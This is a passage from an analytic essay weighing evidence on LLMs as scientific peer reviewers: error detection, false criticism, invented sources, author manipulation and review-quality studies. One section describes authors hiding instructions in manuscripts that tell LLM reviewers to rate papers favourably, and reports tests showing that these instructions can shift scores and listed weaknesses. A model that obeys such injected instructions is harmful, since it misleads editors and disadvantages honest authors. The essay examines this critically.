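With *c* at 0.49, *r* is 0.49 if none of the agreement reflects quality, 0.32 if *q* is 0.25, and zero if all of it does. Cortes and Lawrence's estimates imply that two human reviewers' scores correlated at about 0.46 at NeurIPS in 2014, close to the models' 0.49, though the conference and papers were different. Some of that human agreement may also have reflected a shared liking for fashionable topics or famous laboratories.

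The low correlation between AI and human scores is the better evidence that the models share errors, because models that agreed by recognizing real quality should also agree with people who recognize it. But human scores are noisy, which would keep the correlation low even for a perfect model. Zhao and colleagues found a higher correlation, about 0.35, when they compared newer models with the average of several human scores.

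Researchers who favour AI reviewers sometimes assume that agreement between reviewers is a sign of quality. *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* reports that ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed well with each other and moderately with human experts, though less on subjective criteria. It uses the Spearman–Brown formula to argue that adding an LLM's rating to the others will make decisions more reliable. For *n* judges whose scores correlate at *c*, the formula gives a reliability of *nc* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*), or 0.79 for four judges at 0.49. But mistakes that the models share also raise the correlation, and therefore the calculated reliability.

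Adding one AI review to three human ones is much safer than using four AI reviews. If the model's errors correlate with the humans' errors at 0.1, the AI review reduces the variance as much as a fourth human would, from 0.4*s*² to 0.325*s*². This arrangement becomes risky when the three humans privately consult the same model.

Varying the instructions might make AI reviewers less alike. In *ReviewerToo*, Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) had one model play a theorist, an experimentalist, a harsh critic and other characters, and tested how often the results matched ICLR 2025's decisions to accept or reject. The best single character matched 71.9% of the time. A majority vote of all the characters reached 75.1%, but averaging their recommendations reached only 64.8%. The best result, 81.8%, came from having the model also check the reviewers' claims against the paper and weigh them, which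 seems to have helped more than using different characters. The average human reviewer reached 83.9%, though human reviews had helped to make the decisions.

Planting errors in papers avoids the problem of unknown quality, because the experimenters know which errors a reviewer should find. Alharbi's experiment included errors that reversed the direction of a trend, such as a claim that accuracy fell where the tables showed it rising. With an ordinary reviewing prompt, neither Qwen nor Pixtral caught any of these errors, so an editor who read both reviews would have found that they agreed and that neither mentioned the errors.

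## How AI reviews fail and who bears the cost

Both models in Alharbi's test missed a reversed trend. A reviewer whose model makes this kind of mistake may never find out, but the mistake harms the people who later build on the paper. AI reviews can also criticize sound work, cite sources that don't exist, and reward authors who manipulate the model.

| Failure | Who pays | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
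| Missed flaw | Later researchers, the journal's reputation and, in medicine, patients | Partly. A journal can retract the paper, but not the treatments or studies that relied on it |
| False criticism | Authors | Mostly, through a rebuttal or another submission, but it can take months |
| Invented source | Authors who search for it, and the reviewer if someone notices | Usually, if anyone looks it up before the decision |
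| Manipulation by authors | Honest authors competing for the same places, then readers | Sometimes. Hidden instructions leave evidence, while a rewritten paper looks like any other |

### Hamroun's test of published papers

Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, measured both how harshly LLMs review published articles and how often they miss flaws. Four current LLMs, two proprietary and two with downloadable weights, each reviewed the same 200 articles under a blinded protocol. The articles were published in 2026 in 20 general science, life science and clinical medicine journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Of the 800 reviews, 605 (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection. Hamroun also planted one methodological or statistical flaw, suited to the field, in each manuscript. The weakest model found 17.0% of these flaws and the strongest 60.5%.

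The four models behind the 75.6% average differed widely. One recommended major revision or rejection for 35 of the 200 articles (17.5%), and another did so for all 200. The other two made the remaining 370 such recommendations, so each made at least 170. The most lenient and harshest models disagreed on 165 articles, so an author's result would depend heavily on which model the reviewer used.

Hamroun concludes that the models object to good papers and miss flaws in bad ones. The first claim is less secure, because a published paper may still deserve criticism. Journals often ask for major revisions to papers they later publish, and Hamroun's figure combines those requests with rejections. Human reviewers might also have been harsh on the same articles. In an older experiment that Alharbi cites, Peters and Ceci resubmitted published psychology articles, under invented names, to the journals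 that had printed them. Editors and reviewers failed to recognize nine of the twelve and rejected eight of those nine.

Still, if a model recommends major revision or rejection for every paper, its recommendations don't help an editor choose between them, whatever their quality. The planted-flaw results are more reliable because Hamroun knew what the models should have found. But whether 60.5% is a good result depends on how many of those flaws human experts would have caught.

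### Missed flaws

Human reviewers have done badly on similar tests. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw, while GPT-4 could identify certain flaws. People judging a whole paper probably read it differently than they would if told to look for errors, so the result is a better guide to ordinary reviewing than to what experts can do.

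The main evidence against Hamroun's pessimism is an October 2026 preprint by a team led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California. The preprint extends a 2008 study in which 607 reviewers read three papers on clinical trials without knowing they contained planted errors, such as faulty randomization. The reviewers found 27% of the errors, while 15 LLMs found between 53% and 96%, according to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* Claude Opus 5.5 did best. The models might have seen the 2008 papers in training, so the team also planted the same 14 types of error in randomized trials published in 2026. Opus 5.5 found 99% of them, according to Гоменюк (2026), *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*.

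Some of the gap between 60.5% and 99% probably comes from the choice of models, since half of those in Hamroun's study had downloadable weights. The errors also differed in kind. A model can check a trial report against a short list of standard faults, but the flaws in Hamroun's study varied by field across 20 journals. Two other LLMs, Fable 5 and Opus 5, graded the answers in Rust's study. Anthropic makes both of them and the top-scoring model, although a fixed answer key limited how much the graders could favor it. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, grants that AI is good at spotting errors but objects that this kind of test has little in common with typical review in the life sciences.

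How well an LLM finds flaws also depends on what the reviewer asks it to do. According to *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of planted errors, an early test called *ReviewerGPT?* (2023) found that LLMs were poor at finding flaws when asked to review a whole paper and better when asked specifically for errors. A reviewer who simply asks for a review may therefore get a much weaker check than the best results suggest.

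When a paper contains a real error, it can be hard to tell whether a model found it. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) compares AI reviews with the reasons authors gave for withdrawing their papers. One paper was withdrawn because of a flaw in Lemma 9, and the AI review had complained that the proof of Lemmas 7 and 9 was "not convincingly established". The LLM that graded the answers did not count this as an exact match, so the researchers added a looser standard under which it counted. The complaint points to the right place, but a reviewer could make it about almost any intricate proof, and an editor couldn't tell from it that the lemma is false.

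An error may appear in an AI review without affecting the score. *PaperAnchor* (2026) planted wrong numbers in a paper and had three Claude models review it. The reviews often quoted the wrong numbers, though a review that quotes a number in its summary may only be repeating it. The scores barely fell. For the two smaller models, Haiku and Sonnet, the drop was smaller than the usual difference between two reviews of the same unchanged paper. When the experiments and every table were deleted, Haiku's score didn't fall at all, while the scores from Opus, the largest model, fell more clearly. An editor who looks only at an AI score will miss errors that the text of the review might have revealed.

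When reviewers miss a flaw in a medical trial, it can spread to the guidelines and reviews that cite the trial. Jané and Mvududu's project to audit published trials, described in *Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials* (2026), found 139 research integrity violations in its first two audits. The flawed trials had been cited by 26 clinical guidelines, 94 systematic reviews and 514 articles. A citation doesn't prove that a guideline depended on the trial, but someone now has to check each one. The trials had presumably passed human review, so they show the consequences a missed flaw can have, but they aren't evidence that AI is more likely to miss one.

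### False criticism

Some models report errors in most of the articles they read. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) gave three downloadable models the full texts of articles from eight journals published by MDPI. Gemma 3 27B reported "clear errors" in almost every article. GPT-OSS 120B did so in over 90% of the articles in six of the journals, and its lowest rate was 58%, in *Humanities*. Of the 30 articles the researchers checked, only two had a plausible error, and both cases were too complex to be sure about.

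These models are much weaker than the best current ones, but a careful reviewer might run one like them locally to keep a manuscript confidential. Doing so could expose its authors to more false criticism, at least until institutions provide stronger local models.

Specialized error-checking tools also raise false alarms, and Baumann and colleagues cite rates as high as 35%. They think authors may still find such tools useful for checking their own drafts, since an author can ignore a mistaken warning. A correct warning can also lead to unfair criticism because, as Гоменюк points out, an error in an article doesn't mean that the study is fundamentally flawed.

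False criticism takes up authors' time, most of all at journals, where they have to answer every comment point by point. Li has seen an AI tool produce more than 30 bullet points on a single paper. If each takes 20 minutes to answer, the authors spend more than ten hours responding to a review that took the reviewer a few minutes. Much of the favorable evidence on AI reviews leaves out this work. The authors who rated AAAI's official AI reviews did not have to respond to them, and Li found no study of how AI reviews affect a normal review cycle.

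Li proposes letting editors discard a review if they strongly suspect that AI generated all of it. This would spare authors a lot of pointless work. But an editor who guessed wrong would throw away a human expert's report, and the authors might lose their most useful criticism.

A dishonest reviewer can also use an LLM to produce false criticism. *Evaluating the potential risks of employing large language models in peer review* found that an LLM was very good at writing convincing rejection comments. Rivals could always write unfair reviews, but making the objections sound informed took work. An LLM removes much of that work, and the editor sees only a fluent, detailed report.

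A wrongly rejected paper can go to another journal or the next conference, so the damage to science is often small, even when the delay hurts the authors.

### Invented sources

King and Worthington list fabricated sources among the known worries about AI reviews. For example, a reviewer might cite a nonexistent paper as having already proved the main result. The submitting authors then have to search for it and convince the editor that it doesn't exist.

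A made-up citation is the easiest of the four failures to correct, because a search for the title usually shows within minutes whether the paper exists. It does lasting harm when nobody searches, or when an editor rejects the submission without letting the authors reply. ICML 2026 tried to hold reviewers responsible. Under both of its policies, they faced disciplinary action for any hallucinated content in their reviews, which gave the people who could most easily check a source a reason to do so.

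Real but irrelevant sources are harder to deal with than invented ones, because a title search would find them. The LLM that wrote convincing rejections could also write plausible requests to cite unrelated papers. Authors who want their paper accepted may find it easier to add a citation than to argue. Readers then follow a useless reference, and the cited researcher's citation count rises without good reason.

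### Manipulation by authors

In 2025 *Nature* reported that some authors had put instructions in their manuscripts, hidden from human readers, that told LLMs to review the papers favorably. Zhu and colleagues tested such instructions on GPT-5-mini, using 1,441 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. Some raised the scores only modestly and left the listed strengths and weaknesses largely intact, but others substantially changed both the scores and the weaknesses. Newer models may resist better, but an honest reviewer who uses an LLM can't rely on that, because a hidden instruction can change the review without the reviewer noticing it.

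When Zhu and colleagues wrote, many publishers had no rule that explicitly treated hidden instructions as misconduct. ICML 2026 forbade them and desk-rejected papers containing them. A hidden instruction, once found, is fairly clear evidence against the authors, and a conference can reject the paper even after good reviews.

Baumann and colleagues studied a legal way to get the same benefit. They had LLMs rewrite 60 ICLR 2026 papers with no human oversight and no new experiments. Across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting models and reviewing models, the average AI review score rose by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Most of the changes were stylistic, such as more hedging and emphatic words. The more substantial edits were mostly interpretations that the papers' results didn't support. The rewriting also made the papers more alike.

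Rewriting may improve a paper, since clear writing helps readers. Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can help with readability, but the unsupported interpretations are a reason not to treat the whole gain as an improvement. Human experts could test this by scoring both versions without knowing which was which. If their scores rose by as much as the models' did, the extra points would look like a fair reward for clarity.

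*LLM-REVal* (2025) gives some support to the result. After revision by LLMs, average scores from GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by 0.26 to 0.43 points. But the researchers chose human-written papers for revision only if all three models had scored them below 6. Scores that are low partly by chance tend to rise on a second reading, so some of the increase might have happened without revision. The researchers also found signs that LLM reviewers give lower scores to papers mainly about failures, risks or limitations, even when experts rate those papers about as highly as others. Authors who learned this would have a reason to play down what went wrong in their own work.

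An extra 0.45 points matters a lot if AI scores decide which papers are accepted. Conferences accept a limited share of submissions, so a paper that rises because of automated rewriting pushes out one that wasn't rewritten this way. Unlike hidden instructions, the rewriting breaks no rule, and a conference can't easily undo the result. NeurIPS saw a milder version of this problem in 2024, when it tested an LLM assistant for authors' checklists and found it helpful but open to gaming.

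### Has an AI review harmed a real decision?

Well-documented cases of failed AI reviews are hard to find. The closest evidence is an estimate that AI-assisted reviews at ICLR raised a paper's chance of acceptance by 3.1%. If that is right, some papers probably got in because a reviewer used an LLM, and others were rejected in their place. We can't tell from the estimate which papers were affected, and some that benefited may have deserved acceptance.

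AI reviews are so numerous that some have very likely led to wrong decisions. Baumann and colleagues report that an AI-text detector labelled 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated, about one in five. Authors rarely know that an LLM wrote a review, and they can't show what would have happened with a different reviewer. The near-zero average effect of ICML's permissive policy doesn't show whether AI-written reviews lead to wrong decisions, because that policy forbade reviewers to have a model draft the review.

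Because ICLR publishes its reviews, researchers could take rejected papers where a review labelled as AI-generated gave the lowest score, remove the labels, and ask experts whether that review's objections were correct. They would need to do the same for rejected papers where a human gave the lowest score, since many of those objections will be wrong too.

### What would happen to 1,000 submissions

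Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers and 100 of them have a serious flaw. A model has a detection rate of 60.5%, the highest in Hamroun's test, and a false alarm rate of 17.5%, the lowest share of published articles that any of Hamroun's models marked for major revision or rejection. The two figures may come from different models, so this example may flatter the model. If *p* is the share of flawed papers, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of flagged papers that are really flawed is

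*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The table also shows the results if 300 papers are flawed, and the results for a stronger detector that raises more false alarms. For that detector, the detection rate is Opus 5.5's 96% on the 2008 papers, and the false-alarm figure is the 35% that Baumann and colleagues cite for error-checking tools.

| | 100 flawed, *d* = 60.5%, *f* = 17.5% | 300 flawed, same model | 100 flawed, *d* = 96%, *f* = 35% |
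|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed papers flagged | 61 | 182 | 96 |
| Flawed papers missed | 39 | 118 | 4 |
| Sound papers flagged | 158 | 123 | 315 |
| Share of flags that are right | 28% | 60% | 23% |

If the model alone decided which papers to accept, the first conference would reject 219 papers, 158 of them sound, and accept 39 flawed ones. The better detector would accept almost no flawed papers but would reject about a third of the sound ones. High detection rates like those in Rust's study are therefore not enough to justify letting a model decide.

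If the model only prompts a human to check, the same errors do much less harm. Checking the 219 flagged papers would take 219 hours at an hour each, while three human reviews of every paper at three hours each would take 9,000. Most of the 158 sound papers would survive, provided the person checking could tell the criticism was wrong. Human reviewers would also still have a chance to catch the 39 flaws the model missed. Similarly, Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) reports that research by James Zou, a Stanford computer scientist who studies AI reviewing, supports using AI to spot gaps while people make the judgement calls.

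### Precaution and the cost of doing nothing

The precautionary argument for a ban is that a reviewer who uses AI saves a few hours, while any mistake it makes harms other people, possibly across thousands of papers if a widely used model repeats it. Supporters of a ban can therefore argue that anyone who wants to bring in AI should first prove that it is safe.

Critics of a ban reply that it does harm too. If human reviewers miss about three-quarters of the errors in a trial report, keeping out a tool that finds most of them lets more errors into print. Geekweek suggests that relying on humans alone is becoming dangerous and unethical. One test with planted errors is too little evidence for that claim, but Geekweek is right that the existing system isn't a safe default.

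Delays also do harm. In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) describes a paper he co-wrote on using AI for quality control in peer review, which had been under review for more than six months. He and his co-authors had returned a revision in less than a week, but at least one reviewer was unavailable or didn't respond. Turner proposes using AI to improve papers and leaving the decision to an accountable editor with human reviewers they trust. This wouldn't necessarily have sped up that paper's review, since its editor would still have been waiting for a person.

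In the first example, the model flags 158 sound papers and 61 flawed ones. Rejecting every flagged paper makes sense only if publishing a flawed paper does at least 2.6 times (158 / 61) as much harm as rejecting a sound one. That may well be true of a drug trial, but it is much less likely for a typical conference paper, where a mistake mostly wastes other researchers' time. In both cases, either mistake does more harm than spending an hour on a human check, so a second look is better than automatic rejection.

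The strongest precautionary objection to this arrangement is that reviewers may check less carefully once they have an AI tool. Baumann and colleagues call overreliance a well-documented risk when people work with AI. Suppose each of three reviewers would catch a given flaw 27% of the time, as in the 2008 study, but only 10% of the time if they trusted the model too much. If their misses are independent, the number of flawed papers out of 100 that would get through is as follows.

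| | Reviewers as careful as before | Reviewers who rely on the model |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 39 | not applicable |
| Model that finds 60.5% of flaws | 15 | 29 |
| Model that finds 17% of flaws | 32 | 61 |

Some flaws are hard for everyone to catch, so real misses aren't independent, and the careful reviewers would probably do worse than this. The comparison still shows that a good model helps even if reviewers become much less careful, but that using a weak one lets through more flawed papers than using none, which is when precaution is justified. Reviewers who choose their own chatbots may not know which kind they have, while a journal could test a model on planted flaws before letting reviewers use it.

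## Whether AI makes reviews better

Catching planted flaws is only part of a reviewer's job. A good report also helps the authors improve their paper and helps an editor decide whether to accept it. An LLM could do one of these well and the other badly. Most studies measure how useful or thorough readers find a review, because that is easy to ask. Few can measure whether the papers or the decisions got better.

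### Feedback on a reviewer's draft

An LLM can help reviewers by commenting on their reports instead of reviewing the paper itself. Thakkar and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial at ICLR 2025, in which an LLM system sent reviewers private suggestions on more than 20,000 randomly chosen reports. The system pointed out vague comments, apparent misreadings of the paper and unprofessional remarks, and reviewers were free to ignore it. Of those who got feedback, 27% revised their reports. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) describes the result as a measurable improvement in the clarity and actionability of the human reviews.

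The system chose reports at random, so comparing reviewers who got feedback with those who didn't is fair. Comparing recipients who revised with those who ignored the feedback would be biased, since conscientious reviewers are more likely to revise. The effect on the whole conference was modest because nearly three-quarters of recipients changed nothing. Those who revised added about 80 words on average, or about 22 words per report across everyone who got feedback.

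Giving reviewers AI feedback is also hard to get right socially. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed reviewers who had received such feedback in a live review process. They found both tensions and opportunities, and want these tools to protect reviewers' expertise and sense of responsibility.

A similar tool, REVAS, comments on the reviewer's text without seeing the manuscript or suggesting content for the review. ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing system for conferences on computational linguistics, began offering it in March 2026. Reviewers paste in their list of weaknesses, and REVAS checks whether each comment is specific, verifiable and possible to act on. It now also flags ten poor habits listed in the reviewing guidelines, such as rejecting a method for being too simple. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026)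 reports that the tool flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews and that the edited versions scored better, but REVAS itself did the scoring. Editing a comment until the tool stops flagging it will raise the score, whether or not authors find the new version more useful. As a better test, the organizers plan to check whether authors file fewer complaints about their reviews.

Letting reviewers consult an LLM as they work had a tiny effect at ICML 2026. *How reviewers used LLMs at ICML 2026* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) reports that reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5–7% longer and rated 0.08 points higher in perceived quality, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The extra length explained part of that gain, and the policy had almost no effect on decisions. Many reviewers under the permissive policy didn't use an LLM, so the effect on those who did could be larger.

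### The AAAI pilot

AAAI went much further and had a model write complete reviews. Biswas and colleagues found, as others had, that simply asking a model to review a paper gives poor results, so they split the work into steps:

1. Software converted each PDF to text, and the model received both versions.
2. The model examined the paper in five passes, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations during the evaluation and correctness passes, and search the web for earlier work during the significance pass.
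3. It combined its findings into a draft review, criticized the draft for unsupported claims and inconsistencies with the paper, and revised it.
4. An automated check looked for problems in the final review, and people inspected what it flagged, such as ethical concerns or remarks that gave away the authors' identity.

The system produced all 22,977 reviews in less than a day for under $1 each, using computing credits donated by OpenAI. Each paper also had at least two human reviews in that phase.

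Authors and committee members could then rate the reviews. They marked their agreement with statements about each review on a scale from −2 to 2, and the organizers received 5,834 responses. The AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. These are the five largest advantages and the three disadvantages:

| Criterion | Difference in average rating (positive favors AI) |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
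| Raising points that nobody had considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding too much emphasis on minor issues | −0.38 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |

Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 49.4% agreed that the AI review had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 46.6% agreed that it had found problems a human would have struggled to catch. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

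These ratings probably overstate the quality of the AI reviews. The survey was voluntary, and authors submitted only 575 ratings of AI reviews, covering at most 2.5% of the papers. Everyone knew which review was the AI's. The AI review also gave no verdict, so an author angry about a low score could blame only the human reviewers.

The pooled averages also depend on who gave the ratings. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors, whose own papers are being reviewed, rated every review, human or AI, 0.5 points lower than committee members did, that alone would put the AI reviews ahead by about 0.18 points. The mix of raters can't explain the whole result, because committee members also preferred the AI reviews, though less strongly than authors did.

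Biswas and colleagues also tested their system on published papers after inserting errors into them. It found substantially more of the errors than a single request to an LLM did. The extra steps therefore helped, but the test did not compare the system with people. The errors fell into the same five categories as the system's five passes, so the test may have favored it.

### AI against well-paid reviewers

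AAAI's human reviewers were often overloaded volunteers. King and Worthington compared AI reviews with those of stronger human reviewers, the paid experts who review faculty drafts for Harvard's rapidPeer service. The service asks them to read the whole paper and write at least one and a half to two pages of constructive comments. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated their review's quality as high or very high. The study used 134 human reviews of 124 manuscripts from 2019 to 2026, with two reviews each for ten of the manuscripts.

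Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript under two conditions. In the "matched" condition it received the anonymized paper and the instructions that human reviewers get, but no tools. In the "tuned" condition it had instructions written for an AI and could search the web, which it did 12.4 times per review on average. King and Worthington had GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, compare each AI review with the human one. GPT-5.5 first picked which of seven areas, such as methods, framing and sources, were relevant to the paper, so that a review didn't lose points for ignoring figures that the paper lacked. It compared every pair in both orders, because a model's choice can depend on which text comes first. A review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times.

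The AI review won 132 of the 134 pairs, and in the other two the judge's choice changed with the order of the reviews, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). One of the paper's figures appears to show 134 wins, and EconoTimes found no explanation for the difference, but it hardly affects the conclusion. The judge saw only the two reviews, but the AI review still won at least 132 pairs when the judge could also read the manuscript, according to Dolan's *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (2026).

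Three former journal editors each compared ten pairs of reviews without knowing that one review in each pair came from an AI. They preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements (87%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 95%). The true uncertainty is larger because only three people made all the judgements. The editors had not read the manuscripts, so they could judge how specific and sensible a review seemed but not whether it was right.

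Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, lists objections that he and other researchers have raised. Almost all the papers were quantitative, an LLM generated the criteria for comparing the reviews, and the editors may not have known the papers' fields. He also finds a win rate of nearly 100% suspicious, since social scientists are usually happy with much weaker effects. But a win rate measures how often the judge preferred one side, not by how much. If the AI reviews were always slightly more thorough, a judge that valued thoroughness would pick them every time. Erz accepts that LLMs can review papers well and uses them on his own drafts. He mainly objects to the idea that they could therefore replace people.

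The study didn't track how authors revised their papers, but one author who wasn't part of it found a similar review useful. Turner describes how Paul Bloom, who edits *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, gave Claude a paper he had already submitted to a top journal. Claude recommended rejection and asked for two more studies, and Bloom wished he had consulted it before submitting.

The results also don't apply directly to a journal's decision to accept or reject a paper, because rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper is good enough for a particular journal.

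### Do AI reviews contain more mistakes or fewer?

King and Worthington also checked the claims in the reviews against the manuscripts. In the matched condition, 5.5% of assessments of AI claims found an error (57 of 1,039), compared with 15.9% for human claims (152 of 956). They found no fabricated sources in the AI reviews.

The 45 scientists who judged criticisms of *Nature*-family papers reached a less favorable conclusion. They rated each criticism's correctness and significance, and whether the reviewer had backed it with evidence. The results below come from CMU Paper Reviewer's *Expert Annotation Study*, published by the team that ran the study and also makes an AI reviewing tool.

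| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Average significance (0 to 2) | Criticisms with good evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% |

In this study, 14–18% of the AI criticisms were wrong, compared with about 8% for the best human reviewer of each paper. Newer models may explain part of the gap between the two studies, since one used Claude Opus 4.5 and the other used Claude Opus 4.8. The studies also covered different fields, mostly social science in one and natural science in the other.

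The definition of an error probably matters just as much. King and Worthington counted a claim as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it. Claims that nobody could verify from the manuscript stayed in the total but didn't count as errors. Suppose an AI review wrongly says that a chemical test can't distinguish two proteins. If the manuscript never mentions the point, this mistake would count as an error in the other study but not in King and Worthington's, even if a biologist would recognize it. The same rule would apply to human reviewers, but it would help models more if they more often make general claims that sound plausible.

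The CMU team also compared whole reviews. GPT-5.2 did at least as well as the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers, and at least as well as the lowest-rated one on 73.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 matched or beat the top-rated human on 32.1% of papers, and Gemini 3 Pro did so on 30.3%. For comparison, if an equally good fourth reviewer joined three human reviewers, the fourth would be the best of the four 25% of the time and would beat the worst of the original three 75% of the time. By that standard, Claude and Gemini did about as well as an ordinary extra human reviewer, and GPT-5.2 did better against the best reviewers. Ties counted in the models' favor, so their true performance is somewhat lower.

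### Longer reviews and AI judges

Longer reviews have an advantage in most of these comparisons. Readers judging whether a review is thorough or raises anything new will usually favor the one that makes more points, even if many are trivial.

Fichtl and colleagues pooled the weaknesses that human reviewers had found in each paper and calculated what share of them a given review also found. When they scored a human review, they left that reviewer's own points out of the pool. On ICLR papers, GPT-5's reviews covered 52% of the pool and a typical human review covered 27%. But GPT-5's reviews contained a median of 36 points, compared with 11 for the human ones. Once they adjusted for the number of points, GPT-5 did about as well as a human.

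To adjust, they repeatedly cut each review down to a random selection of as many weaknesses as one human would list. Suppose a review has *N* points, *m* of which mention a particular flaw, and only *K* points survive the cut. The chance that at least one mention survives is

1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With *N* = 36 and *K* = 11, a flaw that the review mentions once survives 31% of the time, and a flaw that it mentions twice survives 52% of the time. So the adjustment is harsh on a long review that makes each point once. A model told to list only its 11 most serious points would probably do better than a random 11. The fairest estimate of an AI reviewer's ability is therefore likely to lie between the raw and adjusted results.

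Telling the model to be brief may also reduce its mistakes. On the CMU team's benchmark, its own tool raised 4.7 points per review, and 95.5% of them met the benchmark's standard. Two rival tools raised 11.1 and 18.6 points per review, and fewer than 60% of theirs met it. The CMU team built both the benchmark and the winning tool, so an outside test would be more convincing. Brevity also has a drawback, since the tool balanced accuracy and coverage best when it could list up to 15 points.

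A model can write detailed reviews without being able to distinguish good papers from bad ones. In Fichtl and colleagues' study, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1,893 words per ICLR review, four times as many as the human reviewers, but its scores had a correlation of −0.01 with the average human scores. The correlation for GPT-5 was 0.62.

Reviews that seem helpful can create more work. GPT-5 proposed an action for every weakness it listed, while human reviewers did so for 69% of theirs. This makes AI reviews look constructive, and AAAI's respondents praised them most often for turning criticism into suggestions. But AI reviewers asked for new experiments or analyses more often than human reviewers, who more often asked for clarifications or changes to the text. Authors rate a review when they first read it, before they know whether the suggested experiments were worth the work.

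AI judges may also prefer text written by other models and give high marks to fluent but generic criticism. Fichtl and colleagues used GPT-5 as a judge even though it had also written some of the reviews, and they conclude that overall quality scores can overestimate how good an AI review is. King and Worthington handled this better by using a judge and a reviewer from different companies. The AI reviews kept their advantage when the human reviews were of similar length or when an AI had rewritten them in its own style. These checks deal with length and style, but a judge can still miss the same errors as the reviewer. If neither model can detect that a criticism is mistaken, the judge will count it as a good point.

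### Why the journal studies disagree

Several studies have compared AI and human reviews of manuscripts submitted to medical journals. They disagree partly because they measured different things.

King and Worthington cite two studies comparing AI and human reviews. Rajakumar and colleagues found that human reviewers of 119 *BMJ Open* articles raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT did. Zancanaro and colleagues had two editors rate reviews of 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal without knowing which reviews came from AI. The AI reviews, written by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, scored higher than the human ones on five of the seven criteria.

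At the BMJ Group, Alahdab and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and 2025, all now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. An experienced editor rated AI and human reviews on eight questions from a standard review-quality questionnaire, using a five-point scale. The AI reviews scored much higher than the human ones at identifying strengths and weaknesses (4.12 against 2.70), commenting on writing, tables and figures (3.72 against 1.80) and being constructive (4.00 against 3.00). But these early results cover only five submissions, with 25 AI reviews and ten human ones, all rated by the same editor. The AI reviews are also not independent tests, because all five models reviewed the same papers. The team plans to cover 200 submissions to four journals, with a second editor and a survey of authors.

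The two studies that favored AI asked editors to score each review on a list of qualities. Reviews that cover everything politely and in order, as LLM reviews tend to, score well by that method. The *BMJ Open* study looked at what the reviews discussed, and there the model's narrower range of points was a disadvantage. *Just Ask the Model* adds that Rajakumar and colleagues' AI reviews paid less attention to interpretation and originality. The same AI review could be well organized and complete by an editor's checklist but miss the point a specialist would have found most interesting.

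An editor's choice depends on which reviews are missing. If no one with the right expertise accepts the invitation, a competent general report helps. If the editor already has two general reports, another adds little, and a specialist's objection is much more useful.

Whether AI makes reviews better also depends on how good the human reviewers are. Bloom has argued that AI should be compared with the median reviewer, who is tired and unpaid, not with an ideal one. But journals could also try to improve the median reviewer's work. Scalene (2026), a newsletter about peer review, reported more evidence in June that paying reviewers brings better and faster reviews.

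### Correctness and contribution

Unlike the studies of review quality, Lu and colleagues' finance study compares a model's judgements with real editorial decisions. They asked GPT-4o to referee papers presented at finance meetings in 2024, using a three-sentence prompt, and averaged its scores over four attempts. A paper whose overall score was one standard deviation higher was 44% more likely to be published in a top-three finance journal within two years, a rise of 2.9 percentage points from a base rate of 6.5%. The result held after they controlled for the authors' universities, publication records and editorial positions. Memory probably doesn't explain it either, because for 90% of the papers the model responded that it didn't know whether they had been published.

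The scores for correctness and exposition (how clearly the paper is written) both predicted publication. Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in 41 accounting papers, where the scores for originality and significance were again uninformative.

This supports leaving the judgement of a paper's importance to people, but the evidence has some gaps. Program committees had already chosen these papers for prestigious meetings, presumably in part because the topics seemed important. If nearly all the papers were important, even a good judge of importance would have found little difference between them. The study also couldn't show that human referees do better, because finance journals keep referee reports confidential. Lu and colleagues point out that referees often disagree widely about the same paper. The outcome is also a human judgement, so a model that disagreed with editors about importance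 would look uninformative even if it later proved right.

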